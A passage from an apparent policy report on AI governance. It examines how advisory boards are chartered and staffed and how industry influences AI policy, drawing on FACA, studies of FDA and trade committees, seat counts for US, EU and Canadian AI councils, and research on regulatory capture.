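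Counts of closed meetings can also make advisory committees seem more secretive than they are. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act* (2016), agencies closed 71.1% of committee meetings in fiscal year 2015, but most of those meetings belonged to panels that review applications for research grants. Without these and similar special panels, the closed share falls to 26.7%. That figure is approximate because the report's text gives 2,589 remaining meetings, while the accompanying table implies 2,346. The Congressional Research Service had not validated the data, which agencies enter themselves.

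According to the same records, 218 of the 1,009 active committees held no meetings that year. The 10,362 representative members, about 14% of all members, did not have to disclose their finances because the government had appointed them to speak for a particular interest. An executive who joins an AI board as an industry representative would also be exempt.

For *Federal Advisory Committees* (2020), auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, chose eleven committees in three departments to examine closely, too few to represent the whole system. Four had missed at least one requirement to renew their charters, settle their recommendations in open meetings or compile minutes. About 29% of the cost entries that the auditors checked in the public database did not match the agencies' own records. Most of the committees that made recommendations tried to track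 what agencies did with them, but many did not publish the full results, which a board needs to do if it wants to hold a government to account.

Agencies and committees told GAO that they had safeguards against improper pressure from officials, such as limits on contact between members and officials outside meetings, but these are their own descriptions of their conduct. The safeguards also don't address the influence that Feinstein and Hemel found, because an official who picks sympathetic members has no need to pressure them afterwards. In response to the audit, the agencies had carried out all nine of GAO's recommendations by February 2026, and the US tax agency had opened the meetings at which two of its committees decide their advice. Congress had still not required committees to put their documents online.

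In a doctoral thesis, *Influence and information in U.S. bureaucracy* (2001), Karty used survey data to test which rules make committees effective. Openness made them slightly less effective, while balanced membership made them much more effective. Karty explains that officials take advice from a balanced committee seriously, but might dismiss the same information from a one-sided committee. That agrees with the formal models, in which advisers with opposed interests are more useful than advisers who share an interest. The finding on openness doesn't imply that meetings should be private, because a committee can seem effective to the people who deal with it while the public has no way to judge what it did.

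### Drug committees, the strongest favourable case

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines. Before it decides, it can present the evidence to a committee of outside doctors and scientists, along with representatives of patients, consumers and industry. The members usually vote on a specific question, such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The meetings are public and can reveal trial results that would otherwise stay confidential. The FDA also publishes the waivers it grants to members with financial conflicts of interest.

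Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, collected all 409 meetings of the FDA's committees on human drugs from 2010 to 2021. By November 2022, the agency had acted in line with 88% of the votes they could compare. For new drugs, the result depends on when one looks:

| Votes on new drugs | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
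|---|---|---|
| FDA approved after a favourable vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| FDA withheld approval after an unfavourable vote | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The later column leaves out eight votes that the committees replaced with new ones. An unfavourable vote was usually followed by a delay, and in a third of cases the FDA eventually approved the drug. For drugs the FDA approved, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. New evidence may have justified many of the late approvals, but the FDA rarely called the committee back to review it.

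Timing also helps to explain a disagreement between studies. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* covers 376 votes from 2008 to 2015. The FDA departed from the advice 22% of the time, and in three-quarters of those cases it was stricter than its advisers. Daval and colleagues concluded that the FDA was more likely to be the lenient side, but the earlier study followed each drug for only a year. In Daval and colleagues' data, the FDA at one year had held back 22 new drugs despite a favourable vote and approved 8 against advice, so it was again the stricter side in close to three-quarters of disagreements.

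Frequent agreement between the FDA and its advisers does not prove that the advisers influence the agency. Daval and colleagues suggest that the advisers may persuade the agency, they may predict what it was going to do anyway, or the agency may arrange the committee to get the answer it wants. Advisers and FDA staff look at the same trials, so they ought to agree often even if neither listens to the other. The consequences of ignoring a vote are better evidence of influence. When the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab against nearly unanimous advice, the public vote turned a technical decision into a controversy.

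An agency can avoid that problem by not consulting a committee. The number of FDA committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021, and earlier research cited by Daval and colleagues found that the share of new drugs that went to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. Officials can also close committees. *Expertise at Risk* (Rangan, 2025) reports that the health department, which includes the FDA, had 264 committees in 2023 and that by July 2025 it had terminated 79 and left 23 inactive.

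The remaining drug committees still disappoint companies and, sometimes, the agency. In June 2026, a committee unanimously backed a Moderna flu vaccine that the FDA had declined to review earlier in the year, as Alvarado (2026) reported in *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*. A month later, another voted against a company's cell therapy for a muscle-wasting disease, in a meeting that Fidler (2026) called contentious in *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*. In the same month, however, advisers narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides that the FDA had restricted on safety grounds. In *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, Fidler (2026) described the evidence for them as thin and the votes as a victory for the health secretary's agenda. A critic of appointed committees would expect such votes, though they don't prove that anyone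 picked the panel to produce them.

Patient and consumer representatives can also have conflicts of interest through the organisations they represent. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* cites an estimate that 68% of patient advocacy organisations receive money from drug, device or biotechnology companies. Few of the representatives have direct financial ties to industry, so a register of personal shareholdings would not reveal this funding. A civil society group that depends on grants from AI developers could have the same conflict, and counting it as an opposing voice would make a board look more balanced than it is.

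### Trade committees, the unfavourable case

The US government also has 27 committees that advise it on trade negotiations. The American Economic Liberties Project classified all 479 of their members during the Biden administration and found that 401 of them, or 84%, represented business. Large corporations and corporate trade associations alone held 69% of the seats. Of the sixteen advisers from the technology sector, fourteen represented companies, and none had a background in consumer protection, civil rights or unions.

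These advisers could read confidential negotiating texts on a website and comment on them, whereas members of Congress had to travel to a secure room to read them. The public could not read the texts at all. If a technology company wanted a trade agreement to include a clause limiting future privacy laws, its adviser could propose the clause long before any privacy group knew about it.

The American Economic Liberties Project campaigns against corporate influence on trade policy, and the director of its trade programme calls past policy "failed", so it has a reason to present the committees in a bad light. Its 84% figure includes small businesses and farm promotion boards, whose interests often differ from those of large technology companies. The figure also counts seats, which show access rather than influence. In a letter, Senator Warren's office goes further and blames the corporate lean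 for trade deals that moved jobs abroad. Proving that would require comparing those deals with the ones different advisers would have produced, which nobody can observe directly.

The government can change the mix of committee members when it wants to. The Biden administration appointed a non-corporate majority to the main trade committee for the first time in almost fifty years, while most other trade committees stayed largely corporate. This improved the balance, but it also fits Feinstein and Hemel's finding that membership follows the party in power, and a later president can reverse it just as easily.

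### What might carry over to AI

Drug committees and trade committees differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which difference matters. Drug advisers are mostly independent experts who vote in public on a narrow question. Trade advisers mostly represent companies with a stake in the outcome, and they comment in private on a wide range of issues. For AI, though, the most important difference is probably who has to produce the evidence.

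A drug company cannot sell a drug until the FDA approves it, so it has to run trials and give the agency the results. An FDA advisory committee then debates data that the agency's staff have also examined. An AI developer can usually release a model without anyone's permission, and it decides which test results a board will see. An AI board could easily copy the FDA committees' public votes, but without the FDA's power to demand data, it might be voting only on the developer's own account of its product.

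Narrow questions would be easier to transfer to an AI board. It could vote on whether the evidence supports using a particular model to schedule pumps in a waterworks, but it couldn't usefully vote on whether AI is safe. Each question would need people with the right expertise, and the FDA finds them by appointing temporary members. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* covers 88 meetings, in which half of the 1,315 participants were temporary members. An AI board could bring in a substation engineer for one meeting and a hospital pharmacist for the next. But each temporary seat gives the appointing official another opportunity to choose a friendly adviser.

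AI models also change faster than medicines. A drug keeps the same chemical formula after approval, but a developer may replace a model several times a year, and the waterworks' contractor may connect each new version without much testing. The FDA's habit of not reconvening its advisers would be a more serious fault in AI oversight.

Operators could supply some of the pressure that the law does not. A power company can refuse to buy a model until the developer provides test results on the kind of equipment the company uses, and several operators on a board could agree on which results to ask for, as far as competition law allows. They would have the most influence over products they buy and almost none over a model that an attacker uses against them, because the developer does not need their business to release it.

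## The charters and membership lists of AI advisory boards

The written rules of the four AI advisory boards compared here leave most control with the governments that created them. On the three boards whose members are easy to count, those governments appointed almost nobody who runs a power grid, a waterworks or a hospital.

### What US law requires

FACA covers most groups that the president or a federal agency sets up or uses to get advice from outsiders. Before such a committee meets, it must file a charter stating its objectives, duties, expected costs and end date. It must announce most of its meetings in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and generally open its meetings and records to the public, as the Congressional Research Service explains. Under the balance rule, a committee's functions matter as well as its members' points of view, so a panel on the strength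 of dams could reasonably consist mostly of engineers.

A government employee must also approve and attend every meeting, and can end one if the public interest requires it. This official approves the agenda too, unless the committee advises the president. The rule makes the official responsible for the committee's compliance, but it also means a committee can't meet to examine its own agency's conduct unless the agency agrees.

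One provision comes close to making the government answer for what it does with advice. When a presidential committee issues a public report, the president has a year to send Congress either proposals for acting on it or reasons for not acting. This duty does not cover committees that advise only an agency head or that give their advice privately.

The act also has gaps. It exempts committees within the Central Intelligence Agency and the Federal Reserve, committees made up entirely of federal employees, and those that the National Academy of Sciences creates. In 2016 it did not cover subcommittees either, and a bill to include them passed the House of Representatives but got no further that year. A board could therefore argue over a draft in a private subcommittee and then adopt it at a short public meeting. When Congress creates a committee without saying whether FACA applies, the host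 agency generally decides, even if the agency would prefer private meetings.

### Why courts enforce openness better than balance

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, met privately at first. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15-member commission. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, quoted a commentator who complained that the public knew only that the members had met and discussed AI. In September 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a non-profit research group, sued to open the meetings and records. EPIC's *Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief* (2019) relied on the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) and four other statutes. FACA does not specify who may sue or what the penalty is for violating it.

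In December 2019, Judge Trevor McFadden ruled for EPIC that the commission was an agency under the Freedom of Information Act, so it had to release existing documents on request. He sided with EPIC again in *EPIC v AI Commission* (2020), holding that FACA could also bind the commission, which would require it to announce its meetings, open them to the public and publish its records without waiting for a request. The exemption for committees of officials didn't apply because the members, as Bloomberg Law's *AI Panel Led by Former Google Head Must Meet in Open* (2020) noted, were not federal employees.

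The commission then scheduled its first public plenary meeting for 20 July 2020, according to EPIC (2020). That was nearly ten months after the lawsuit began and about seven months before the commission delivered its final report. The two sides settled the rest of the case a year later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021). Outsiders can therefore enforce openness in court, but a short-lived board may finish much of its work first. EPIC's victory also did not change the commission's membership.

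It is harder for an outsider to challenge a committee's membership than a closed meeting. A judge can easily tell whether a meeting was open, but must decide which points of view count before judging whether a committee is "fairly balanced", and FACA doesn't list them. In a 1989 case about a food safety committee with no consumer advocates, one appeals judge in Washington thought that courts could not decide the question, another found the committee balanced, and the third found it unbalanced. In 2008, another appeals court turned away public health groups that wanted a representative on the US trade committees, because it found no standard in the law that it could apply.

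Challengers occasionally win cases over whether a committee's membership is balanced. In 2020, a federal judge in Washington ruled against a presidential commission on policing whose members all came from law enforcement, and barred it from publishing its report until it complied with the act. That commission was unusually one-sided. A board with ten technology executives and one consumer advocate would be much harder to challenge, because the government could point to the advocate as evidence of balance.

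### The Homeland Security board's exemption

The Secretary of Homeland Security has an unusual power to create advisory committees and exempt them from the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA). Alejandro Mayorkas used this power for the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, which President Biden had ordered him to establish. The Department of Homeland Security's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024) gives one reason for the exemption, the "sensitive nature of the subject matter".

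Some confidentiality is justified. A utility executive would be foolish to describe an unrepaired weakness in a public meeting, and a developer may know of a dangerous capability that it hasn't yet fixed. But FACA already lets agencies close meetings for specified reasons, and the department's Homeland Security Advisory Council operated under the act. A full exemption also removed the duties to announce meetings, open the non-sensitive ones and publish records. Journalists could still request the department's documents under the Freedom of Information Act, but they would have to know what to ask for.

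The board could have up to 35 members in addition to the Secretary, who appointed them for two-year terms and could dismiss them at any time. In January 2025, a new administration ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees. The Secretary also chaired the board, without a vote, and chose the vice chair. This gave members direct access to the person who could act on their advice, but it also put the official whose conduct a board might examine in charge of its meetings.

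Everyone on the board was a representative member. None could serve as a "special government employee", the status that subjects many outside advisers to federal ethics rules and financial disclosure. The lack of disclosure may matter little here, because it is already obvious that the head of OpenAI has an interest in the company. It would be more useful to know about less obvious investments, or a civil society group's funding from developers.

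The department promised "balanced membership" but made one of its own offices responsible for achieving it. An excluded group had no claim under FACA, so it could do little except complain to the officials who had excluded it.

As written, the board's mandate also leaned more toward advising infrastructure operators on using AI safely than toward questioning developers about the safety of their models. The notice mentions guardrails for operators' use of AI but gives the board no duty to examine how developers test or release their models. Members could still raise the subject, since the list of topics was open-ended.

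### Three other sets of rules

President Trump created the current science council through a January 2025 executive order, reproduced in the Federal Register's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025). The president appoints the outside members, who should have "diverse perspectives", according to the Benton Institute's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*. The order set up the council for two years, and another order continued it in September 2025, according to the Federal Register.

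The White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025) assigns the president's functions under FACA, "insofar as" the act may apply, to the Secretary of Energy, except for reporting to Congress. The president therefore keeps the duty to respond to public reports. If the act applies and the council publishes its commissioned report on AI risk, Congress should hear within a year what the president intends to do about it.

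Article 67 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, establishes an Advisory Forum to advise the European Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states. The Commission appoints the Forum's members, but it must balance commercial with non-commercial interests, and small companies with larger ones. The explainer *The Advisory Forum* (2026) on artificialintelligenceact.eu says that members elect two co-chairs, write their own rules of procedure, meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report. The Forum gives opinions when the Commission or the AI Board requests them. The Commission must also consult it when preparing requests for technical standards, which will determine much of what the law requires in practice.

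Canada has the least formal arrangement of the four. Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a National Council on Artificial Intelligence in October 2026 to give "independent, practical advice". A small team in the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister, supports the council, while ministers remain accountable for decisions, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Carney will also "play an active role" in setting the agenda, as The Canadian Press' *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role'* (2026) reported. His office says this is because AI cuts across departments. That is certainly true of infrastructure, where a hospital's power supply concerns both health and energy officials. But a council that depends on the prime minister for its agenda will struggle to pursue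 a question he would like to avoid.

| | Homeland Security board | US science council | EU Advisory Forum | Canada's national council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | The Secretary | The president | The European Commission | The prime minister |
| Who dismisses? | The Secretary, at will | Normally the president, as the appointing official | Not stated in Article 67 | Not stated at launch |
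| Balance rule | "Balanced membership", overseen by the department | FACA's "fairly balanced", where the act applies | Commercial and non-commercial; small and large firms | None stated |
| Openness | No duty to open meetings or publish records | FACA's rules on meetings and records, where the act applies | Public annual report; public register of members and meetings | None stated |
| Disclosure of conflicts | No federal ethics filing for representative members | Depends on each member's legal status | Not stated in Article 67 | None stated |
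| Who sets the agenda? | The Secretary, as chair | White House officials co-chair and can commission reports | The Commission and AI Board request opinions; members elect the co-chairs | The prime minister takes an "active role" |
| Duty to reply to advice | None | The president must respond to public reports, where FACA applies | None in Article 67 | None stated |

On paper, the EU Forum has the most independence and the science council has the strongest claim to a reply, but no board has both. No board's rules let it demand documents or test results from an AI developer, so all four depend on what companies choose to share.

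Written rules also have to take effect in time. The Commission finished selecting the Forum's members nine months after applications closed, according to *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). The Forum was therefore not in place while officials worked on guidelines for high-risk AI and on amendments to the AI Act. A month after its creation, it still had no co-chairs or rules of procedure. ECNL campaigned for a faster start and has a member on the Forum, so it has an interest in the matter, but the dates are easy to check.

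### Counting the seats

Seat counts depend heavily on how one classifies people. The table below counts each person once, by their main occupation when appointed, or by their best-known post if they had already left it. "Business" includes investors and consultants. "Civil society" means advocacy groups and other non-profits, excluding universities and research institutes. The Homeland Security board figures come from the department's list of the board's first 22 members, reproduced in SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024). The science council figures cover its first 13 appointments and exclude its two co-chairs, who were White House officials.

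| Members' background | Homeland Security board | US science council | Canada's national council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 13 (59%) | 12 (92%) | 6 (46%) |
| Universities and research institutes | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Current and former officials | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Civil society | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 13 | 13 |

Some members fit two rows of the table. John Martinis, the science council's one academic, also co-founded a quantum computing company. Among the Canadian members, the table lists Ajay Agrawal, an economist who co-founded an investment firm, under business, and Sanja Fidler, a computer scientist who has launched a company, as a researcher. Swapping the two would leave the totals unchanged. But if any commercial role counts as a business background, at least eight of the 13 Canadian members have one.

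Both American boards had room to add a hospital director or a consumer advocate without removing an executive. The Homeland Security board began with 13 of its 35 places empty. The science council may have up to 24 members, including the co-chairs. Its first appointments left nine places empty, and the White House promised to fill more of them soon.

The two people on both American lists, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD, run companies that make AI chips. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had its chief executive on the first list and its co-founder Sergey Brin on the second. Feinstein and Hemel found that advisers' politics usually change with the president, but these companies had seats under presidents of both parties, unlike the civil rights groups, the airline and the local officials. The two boards have different jobs, so one did not simply replace the other. Even so, a large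 technology company may need a friendly administration less than a civil rights group does to get a seat.

The EU's advisory groups are larger, and their members are harder to classify. The expert group that advised the European Commission on AI from 2018 had 52 members from industry, universities and civil society. The Commission reports that it selected the new Forum's 174 members from more than 700 applications, which left it plenty of choice within the balance rule.

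ECNL counted 36 members from organisations registered as non-profits, or 21% of the Forum, and argues that this falls short of the balance the law requires. That figure alone can't show whether the Forum is balanced, because Article 67 requires a balance between commercial interests and all non-commercial ones, and academics may count as non-commercial. For non-commercial members to make up half the Forum, another 51 of its members would have to qualify. Whether they do depends on how many members are academics and how one classifies a professor who also owns a start-up.

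Non-profit status is a poor test of public interest. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, is a non-profit. Its chair, Chuck Robbins of the network equipment company Cisco, sat on the Homeland Security board. A trade association for AI developers could also register as a non-profit and lobby for lighter rules.

Five of the Homeland Security board's 22 members, or 23%, had a non-profit other than a university as their main organisation, including one from the Brookings Institution, a think tank. This is slightly more than the EU Forum's share, even though no outside rule required the American board to be balanced. One appointment either way would change the order, so the ranking means little. Still, the comparison suggests that an official who wants critics on a board can appoint them without a strict law, and that a strict law does not guarantee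 many of them.

### How many operators sat on the Homeland Security board?

The Homeland Security board is the natural place to look for operators because its whole purpose was to protect critical infrastructure. If an operator is an organisation whose main business is running a physical service or supply that the public depends on, the board had two:

- Ed Bastian, chief executive of Delta Air Lines (transport)
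- Vicki Hollub, chief executive of Occidental Petroleum (energy)

The total rises quickly under broader definitions. The official list of sectors includes information technology, communications and the defence industry, so the broader counts have some basis in government policy.

| Definition of an operator | Members it adds | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Company whose main business is a physical service or supply | Delta, Occidental | 2 |
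| Also governments that own utilities, ports or airports | The mayor of Seattle, the governor of Maryland | 4 |
| Also defence manufacturers | Northrop Grumman | 5 |
| Also cloud computing providers | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Alphabet, IBM | 9 |
| Also suppliers of telecoms equipment | Cisco | 10 |
| Also all other hardware and software companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, AMD, Adobe | 15 |

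The department could therefore truthfully describe more than half of its board as coming from critical infrastructure. But the main reasons to include operators are that they know the equipment and, as customers, have interests opposed to the developers'. The four cloud providers run systems that banks and hospitals depend on, but they also build and sell AI. If a model fails in a control room, they may well side with the supplier. Counting them as operators makes the board look more balanced without adding anyone who has a reason to challenge the developers on who should pay.

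The mayor of Seattle is probably the closest the board came to an operator of water or power. The city owns an electric utility and a water utility, so its mayor answers to voters when either one fails. But he joined as a mayor with a role in the national association of mayors, and he was not an engineer who knew the operating limits of the city's pumps.

Customers and suppliers do disagree in practice. Less than three months after the department announced the board, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, and Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights. Bastian put the cost at $500 million. Delta blamed CrowdStrike and Microsoft, and Microsoft replied that Delta had failed to modernise its systems. AI did not cause the failure, but Delta and Microsoft both had seats on a board about the safety of software in infrastructure, and they disagreed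 about the kind of question such a board ought to examine. Because the board was exempt from FACA, the department did not have to tell the public whether the board discussed it.

Operators can also be enthusiastic customers for AI. When Bastian joined, he praised AI tools for crew scheduling and turbulence prediction, though he also hoped AI would not disrupt transport or its workers' jobs. An airline that saves fuel with AI may share the developers' interest in light regulation until the software fails.

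### The sectors with no seat

The department's announcement named several kinds of company that the board's recommendations were meant to help, including "pipeline and power grid operators, and internet service providers". No company whose main business is running a power grid or providing internet access had a seat. Arati Prabhakar, the president's science adviser and a member of the board, gave energy, banking, health care and communications as examples of the infrastructure that needed protection. The only operator on the board from any of these sectors was an oil company.

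Under the narrow definition, these were the most notable absences:

- Water and wastewater
- Electricity, including nuclear power
- Hospitals and other health care
- Banks and other financial services
- Telephone and internet carriers
- Food and agriculture

Railways, ports and pipeline companies were also missing. Delta's seat technically covered their sector, but an airline's chief executive is unlikely to know much about railway signals. Even a board with one seat for each of the sixteen sectors would leave out most kinds of operator.

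The science council had no grid, water or hospital operator among its first 13 members either. Two members, Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard, lead companies that develop nuclear fission and fusion reactors, respectively. They know about energy, but their companies could gain from AI's growing demand for electricity, so they have less reason than an ordinary utility to object if that growth strains the grid.

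In Canada, the member closest to being a current operator is Michelle Zatlyn, co-founder of Cloudflare, which protects websites and carries much of their traffic. Another member, Louis Vachon, used to run a bank. No member was appointed from a utility, a railway or a hospital.

The EU's balance rule would not fix this problem. It distinguishes commercial from non-commercial members and small firms from large ones, but not companies that sell AI from companies that have to rely on it. A power company and an AI developer both count as commercial, so the Commission could satisfy Article 67 without appointing a single operator. The EU's cybersecurity agency has a permanent seat and brings some knowledge of attacks on infrastructure, but it is not responsible for restoring power after an attack.

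### The objection to Canada's council

Canada's council drew a public objection within weeks, in AI by All's open letter *Canada's National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*. The campaigners mapped the members' backgrounds and found nobody who clearly represented civil society or community organisations, and no dedicated seats for Indigenous peoples, workers, disabled people or young people. They acknowledge the members' expertise but argue that the council lacks knowledge of matters such as social policy, mental health and the environment. Their first demand is wider representation, with a separate nation-to-nation process for Indigenous peoples.

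The government had explained the mix by saying that AI now requires an "increasingly wide range of expertise and experience", and it promised researchers, entrepreneurs, investors, public servants and experts on AI safety. The safety experts include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who has become a leading voice on its dangers, and Gillian Hadfield, who studies how to align and govern it. The lack of civil society seats therefore doesn't mean that everyone on the council will approve of what developers do.

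The government also consults some of the missing groups through other bodies. It launched an advisory council on AI and culture in March 2026, and one on AI and labour first met three days after the national council's launch, according to The Canadian Press. BetaKit's *Canada to create AI and Labour Advisory Council, Solomon says* reported that the labour council was meant to keep regular contact with labour leaders. An older council advises the industry minister on technical matters, and a separate group advises on AI safety. The industry ministry, ISED, says the national council supplements these bodies and does not replace them.

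Separate councils may give workers more time to speak than a single seat would. But a union leader on the labour council can't question an investor on the national one, and in Krishna and Morgan's model, advisers with opposed interests reveal the most when each can answer the other. The councils are also unlikely to have equal influence. The national council reports to the prime minister, who has taken charge of its agenda, and it may send him a recommendation on AI and jobs before the labour council has discussed it.

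The letter covers conflicts of interest in less detail, although the announcement suggests that some members may have them. One of the council's tasks is to advise on "fostering national champions", meaning Canadian AI companies that could compete globally. Jordan Jacobs and Agrawal both co-founded firms that invest in AI companies. They were presumably chosen for their knowledge of the market, but their firms could profit if the government supports a company in which those firms hold a stake.

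Researchers can also depend on government money. BetaKit's *Federal government launches new national AI council* (2026) links to its earlier reports that Bengio's research organisation, LawZero, had received backing from Canada and Germany, and that the AI institute Mila, which another member leads, was negotiating for new federal funding. A rule requiring members to declare only their shareholdings would not cover some of the most important ties on this council, though neither fact suggests that the two members' advice is dishonest.

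Some members also have a stake in the strategy. Agrawal and Patrick Pichette both served on the task force that advised on it, and Pichette now runs the government's new Digital Transformation Agency. They will know why the government made its choices but may be reluctant to call them mistaken. New members from outside the original group would find that easier.

### How much a seat is worth

Members differ in how useful and influential they are, which seat counts don't measure. A chief executive can commit a company to something, but may not know how its software behaves on a thirty-year-old controller. A member may send a deputy, and staff may write most of the advice before the members see it. Seat counts also don't show whether the two operators on the Homeland Security board spoke up, or whether anyone listened. The board's 13 business members did not necessarily agree with one another,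 because OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals, and Nvidia sells chips to companies that compete with each other.

Some members also gain more from a seat than others. The head of Microsoft can probably meet a cabinet secretary without belonging to a board, but the manager of a small water department and most civil rights lawyers probably can't. A board on which business holds 59% of the seats could therefore still narrow the gap in access if it lets the other members meet officials they otherwise wouldn't. It could also widen the gap by giving companies a new and respectable place to make their case. To tell which happened, researchers would need to know how often each side met the officials outside the board, both before and after the board was created.

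## Interviews and document studies of industry influence on AI policy

Besides sitting on advisory boards, companies can influence AI policy by meeting officials privately, commenting on proposed rules, testifying to legislators and funding research. Researchers have studied these channels by interviewing policy experts and by analysing what companies write and say in public.

### What policy experts told interviewers

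*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), an early study, drew on 17 interviews from January and February 2024. The researchers found experts through workplaces, published lists, web searches and personal referrals. Two interviews were with current or former congressional staffers, five with academics and other researchers, six with people in American civil society and four with Europeans. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewer showed the experts a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked what was missing and which ways mattered most in AI.

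| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | A company's voluntary safety policy becomes the starting point for regulation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Influence on universities | 10 | Funding laboratories or supplying their computing power |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of a model's training data |
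| Status | 7 | Officials defer to engineers and famous executives |
| Influence on the media | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

Industry can set the agenda simply by keeping the discussion technical. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which the military knows better and can produce at will. A British expert said that technical debates shut out groups that have a stake in the policy but no engineers.

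Most of the experts feared weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against their competitors, the danger Dickinson emphasises. Most did not think industry had already captured US policy. They named 14 goals for regulation in the public interest, and preventing harm was the only one that came up in more than half of the interviews. With so little agreement about what the public interest is, experts could easily disagree about whether a given policy goes against it.

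Wei and colleagues warn that too many industry members on advisory councils could enable capture, but they also list appointed boards among possible safeguards. Their other proposals include more technical staff in government and civil society, independent research funding, stricter ethics rules for officials who leave for industry, and access for civil society before anyone drafts a bill. Most of the study's interviewees doubted that transparency rules alone would be enough.

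The counts show how many experts mentioned a channel, not how much it changes policy. The table of channels shown to the experts may have prompted some of their answers, and experts who follow the same news may repeat the same stories. Leaving out developers avoided self-serving accounts, but it meant that nobody from the companies could confirm or dispute what others said about the companies' motives. By design, the study covered only harmful influence, so it can't show how often industry advice improved a policy.

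Later work has covered more cases, but with less direct evidence. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) defined 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common mechanisms were shaping public narratives and breaking or stretching existing laws. By contrast, Wei and colleagues' interviewees had said relatively little about law enforcement, perhaps because no rules specific to general-purpose AI were yet in force. Journalists report lawsuits more readily than private meetings, however, so news articles are a poor guide to which mechanisms are most common. Birhane and colleagues call capture an emergency, although they acknowledge that their study doesn't measure how much of it occurs.

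### Information capture

*Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) offers a theory of how a company could gain control of a policy without persuading or befriending anyone. It traces the problem to the legal requirement that US agencies consider all the comments they receive on a proposed rule, with no limit on how much a participant may send. If an agency proposed a rule on AI in electricity substations and a developer filed 3,000 pages about it, the agency's staff would have to work through them, and a consumer group with two employees would probably stop participating. The agency would then hear mainly from the developer, even if every page were accurate.

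This can happen even when officials are determined to resist industry pressure, or when nobody intends it. Wagner calls the underlying problem "filter failure", because participants have little reason to select and condense what they send. Open records don't solve it, since few outsiders have the resources to read them.

Tran and colleagues looked for information capture in comments on AI policy. They chose 40 dockets, the files for proposed rules or requests for information, from ten federal agencies. Each docket had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. The dockets contained 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped 10,452 that were under two pages long, mostly from individuals, as well as mass mailings and files without usable text. The remaining 2,664 came largely from organisations.

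An AI model then extracted the sources that each comment cited. The researchers checked its output against 101 documents that they had marked by hand. About 80% of the citations it extracted were correct, and it found between 81% and 90% of the hand-marked citations, depending on their form. Another AI model classified sources that simple rules could not sort. The researchers kept only its high-confidence answers and classified the remaining sources themselves. In a sample of 623 high-confidence answers, 620 were right.

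Businesses cited less evidence than every other group except individuals. The table's last column applies the study's ratios to its estimate that a business comment of typical length contains about four citations.

| Commenter | Citations relative to business, at equal length | Citations in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 | 9.6 |
| Civil society | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 8.6 |
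| Trade associations | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Businesses | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Individuals | 0.62 | 2.5 |

The differences among the top four groups may be due to chance. Compared with businesses, universities cited research articles about eight times as often, and trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often. Trade associations usually represent companies, so a developer may be leaving some citations to its association.

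Of the 779 commenters in this part of the study, 56% cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 of them made 55% of all the self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. A board that wants independent evidence should therefore check who produced it, whichever member brings it. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of the citations were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38% for universities. Tran and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory, and it rests on only 117 business citations.

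They conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the idea of information capture. That seems fair about citations, but the comparison holds length constant, and length is central to Wagner's theory. A company that sends 100 pages with 40 citations cites less per page than a university that sends ten pages with ten citations, but officials still have to read the 100 pages. A developer that describes its own unpublished tests may also have nothing to cite. The study did not measure whether any of the evidence changed a regulator's mind.

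The shortage of business evidence fits what experts told Wei and colleagues. Only one interviewee mentioned companies overloading officials with information, while nine mentioned companies withholding it or sharing it selectively. In AI policy, officials may have more trouble getting information from developers than coping with too much of it.

### What happens before the public comments

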